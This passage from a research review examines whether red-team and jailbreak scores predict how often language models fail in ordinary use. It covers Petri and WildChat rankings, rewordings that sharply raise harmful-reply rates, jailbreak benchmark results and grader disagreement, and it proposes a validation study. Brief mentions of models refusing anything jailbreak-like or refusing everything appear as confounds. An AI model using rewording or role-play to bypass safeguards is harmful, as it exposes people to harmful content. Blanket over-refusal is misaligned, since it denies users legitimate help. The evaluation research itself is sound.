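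This comparison doesn't test optimized attacks. OpenAI selected the Challenging Prompts because they had already caused failures, but nobody repeatedly rewrote them until a model failed, as an attacker would. Because the prompts are real messages, Williams and colleagues expected them to predict real rates at least as well as handwritten tests do. Optimized attacks are further from ordinary use and might predict natural rates less well. But they might also have produced some extremism failures, revealing a difference between models that all scored zero. The comparison doesn't show which effect is larger.

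### Agreement between Petri and WildChat

A comparison across models gave a much more favorable result. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models by how often they misbehaved on ordinary WildChat prompts, then compared the ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool. For the 11 models in both rankings, the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) was 0.973, and the rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Two rankings that were identical except for one model placed two positions higher or lower would give the same figures.

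One of Sheahan and Carroll's two explanations is that models have a general safety trait, so a model that behaves better in everyday conversations also behaves better when it has a chance to deceive its developers. In that case, either test could partly substitute for the other.

The more cautious explanation is that common, minor faults largely determine Petri's overall scores. Petri's scenarios target deception, sabotage of oversight and similar dangers, but a model can also lose points in them for making things up or complying too readily. Suppose model A shows minor faults in 20% of conversations and serious ones in 0.1%, while model B shows minor faults in 10% and serious ones in 0.4%. Any test that counts all faults equally will rank B as safer, although its serious faults are four times as common. Two such tests could therefore agree perfectly and both be wrong about which model fails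 seriously more often.

The WildChat ranking must depend mostly on common faults. The judge, GPT-5.4, had no list of specific failures to look for and flagged any reply in which it saw a problem. Each model answered only 10,000 prompts, so a failure that occurs once in 100,000 replies had about a 10% chance of appearing at all. It is still unknown whether Petri's ranking would stay the same if only serious failures were counted. Researchers could find out by scoring the Petri transcripts separately for each kind of failure.

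Progress over time could also explain some of the agreement. Newer models generally did better in both sets of results. If each developer's newer models improve on every test, two tests can rank models similarly even if they measure unrelated things. A fairer comparison would use models released at about the same time.

The sample is also small, with only 11 models. If they were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would be roughly 0.90 to 0.99, but models from the same company share data and training methods. Sheahan and Carroll took the Petri scores from a published chart where some points had no labels, so they used release dates to infer which models those points represented. The judge's possible bias towards OpenAI's models could also affect the correlation.

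Most importantly, WildChat is only a substitute for real traffic. Sheahan and Carroll could check it for OpenAI's models by ranking them on each behavior, once by WildChat rate and once by real rate. The average rank correlation over 18 behaviors was 0.57, unlikely to be due to chance but far from 0.97. The researchers had no real rates for the other companies' models. The Petri result is therefore good evidence that two tests agree about overall quality, but only indirect evidence that a red-team score predicts how often users encounter a particular failure.

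### The effect of rewording

Most attack sets use a fixed list of prompts, which makes results easy to repeat. But Angell and colleagues tested plain rewordings written by another model (Grok-3), and these often changed the failure probability by several powers of ten.

They checked this by drawing 100 replies to each of 100 requests, first with the original wording and then with the rewording they had estimated to be worst. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

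Rewording can also change which model looks safest. These are their estimates for the question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender:

| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 0.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 0.14% |

Qwen2.5-7B appears to be the safest of the three models with the original wording, but with each model's worst rewording, it is about 100 times as likely as the others to give a harmful answer. Although the smallest figures are unreliable, the difference between 14% and 0.15% is large enough to matter, and testing only the original question wouldn't have revealed it.

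The number of replies drawn per request can also change which model appears safer. When Angell and colleagues drew only a few replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B. With 1,000 replies per request, the order reversed.

A fixed attack set is much better for estimating how often a model fails on the wordings in the set than how often it fails on a topic. Suppose a request has 25 equally common wordings, and a model fails 28% of the time on one and almost never on the rest. People who make the request will get a harmful answer about 1.1% of the time. An evaluator who picks one wording at random has a 96% chance of finding a rate near zero and a 4% chance of finding 28%. Neither result is close to 1.1%, and sampling more replies to the same wording won't help.

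Averaging over hundreds of requests cancels some of this error, so an overall ranking of models can still be meaningful even if the results for individual requests are not. Using several wordings of each request would help more. But an average over 25 rewordings matches the natural failure rate only if users choose among them about equally often, and Grok-3's rewordings may not resemble what users write.

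### Jailbreak tests that include plain requests

No published study appears to have compared models' failure rates in benign, everyday use with the success rates of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the models' safeguards. A little-known paper or a company's unpublished analysis may exist. The nearest published work compares jailbreaks with plainly worded harmful requests, which are also rare in ordinary conversations.

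The most recent example is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. It tested eight open models on 264 harmful requests, first as written and then rewritten using known jailbreak techniques such as role-play. The average share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, though the effect varied greatly by hazard.

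| Hazard | Unsafe replies to plain requests | Unsafe replies under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.2% | 14.8% |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% |

The rates for plain requests differ 13-fold, but the rates under attack are nearly the same. For these four hazards, an evaluator could therefore learn almost nothing from the attack results alone about which failures were most common without an attack. Each rate for plain requests comes from only 192 replies, so the 1.6% for violent crimes is three unsafe replies, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 4.5%. Even so, the difference between violent crimes and sexual content is far too large to be due to chance.

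Results also varied by model. On average, the three smaller models gave unsafe replies about 21 percentage points more often under attack. Three of the five larger ones (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, that they may not have understood the altered requests, or that the graders may have made mistakes. The models may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. That training could give a model an excellent attack score without reducing its failures in ordinary use, where few messages look like jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues conclude that safety on plain requests and resistance to attack are "related but separate" properties.

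*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) makes a similar comparison in ten languages. Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe replies for most models and languages, but one attack slightly lowered GPT-4o's rate in Turkish.

The plain requests in such tests are still very different from ordinary messages. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with about 9,000 real chat messages, using two measures of text similarity. Requests within the sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Kaur points out that a clean result on such a set places no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use unless the evaluator assumes some link between results on the set and failures in ordinary use. The sets might resemble real attacks more closely, but there is no large public collection of real attacks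 to check this against.

Measured attack success can also depend heavily on the grader. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and gave them to three open models. A keyword-matching grader judged 96.0% of these attacks successful, while a language model with detailed scoring instructions judged 2.7% successful. Comparing published attack scores with natural failure rates from a different grader could therefore create or hide a correlation, so the same grader has to label both sets of responses.

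### A study that would settle the question

*Reality Check* (2025), a proposal for new ways to evaluate AI, suggests combining red-teaming with field tests to find out whether weaknesses that attackers discover also appear in regular use. A study large enough to measure all three correlations could work as follows:

1. Several developers agree on a list of behaviors that can occur both under attack and in ordinary use, including common failures such as inventing tool results as well as disallowed content.
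2. Before each release, an outside team attacks the model with a fixed budget and scores it on every behavior. The team uses several wordings of each request and deposits the scores with an independent body.
3. The researchers register the predictions they will draw from the scores and the formula for converting scores into rates.
4. After release, analysts who haven't seen the scores measure each behavior's rate in a random sample of live traffic, using the same graders as the attack team.
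5. The independent body compares the two sets of figures and publishes the result, whatever it is.

The main constraint is the number of models. The study would need about 14 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7 across them, about 29 for a correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for 0.3. Measuring more behaviors helps less than adding models, because a model's scores on different behaviors tend to be correlated, as the Challenging Prompts scores were.

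Imprecise estimates of natural rates would also weaken the measured correlation. Suppose the true rates of a behavior differ between models by a typical factor of 1.6, and each model's sample contains about ten failures. Sampling error would make a true correlation of 0.7 look like about 0.6. With 100 failures per model, it would look like 0.69. For a behavior that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies, finding 100 failures would take about two million replies per model.

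The attacks have to succeed much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. Kaur compares two hypothetical attack campaigns that both succeed against 90% of unsafe models. The first succeeds against 10% of safe models, so if it fails, the odds that the model is safe become nine times as high. The second succeeds against 85% of safe models, so if it fails, those odds rise by only half. Attacks that work on nearly every model, or on none, are no use for ranking them, so the outside team would need to test its attacks beforehand on models with known differences in safety.

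The researchers would then have to rule out other explanations for any correlation they found. More capable models might do better on both measures because they follow instructions better. They could compare models of similar capability and age, or subtract the part of each measure that capability and release date predict, although this requires more models. They should also check how often each model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would do well on both measures despite being useless.

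Safeguards around a model can lower the success rate of red-team attacks without lowering the natural failure rate. For example, a filter that blocks messages resembling known jailbreaks might cut attack success from 30% to 3% while the rate of invented tool results stayed the same. The study should attack both the product as users receive it and the model without its filters. It should measure natural failures before and after filtering in the same way.

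Differences between users could hide a real correlation between attack scores and natural failure rates. If one company's customers mostly write software and another's mostly discuss their relationships, the second company will probably see more failures related to emotional reliance, even if its model is better. To control for this, researchers could also have each model reply to the same sample of real conversations. If attack scores predicted failure rates on that sample but not in live traffic, the difference in users would be the likely reason.

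The attack scores should also have to predict better than the previous-rate baseline, which assumes that rates don't change. OpenAI could try a smaller version of the study with data it already has. It has measured the real rates of 20 behaviors in four releases. A team that hadn't seen those rates could attack the same four models and try to predict which rates rose and which fell. This would test only the correlation across releases at one company, but it would extend the comparison to optimized attacks and to the 11 behaviors that the Challenging Prompts comparison left out.
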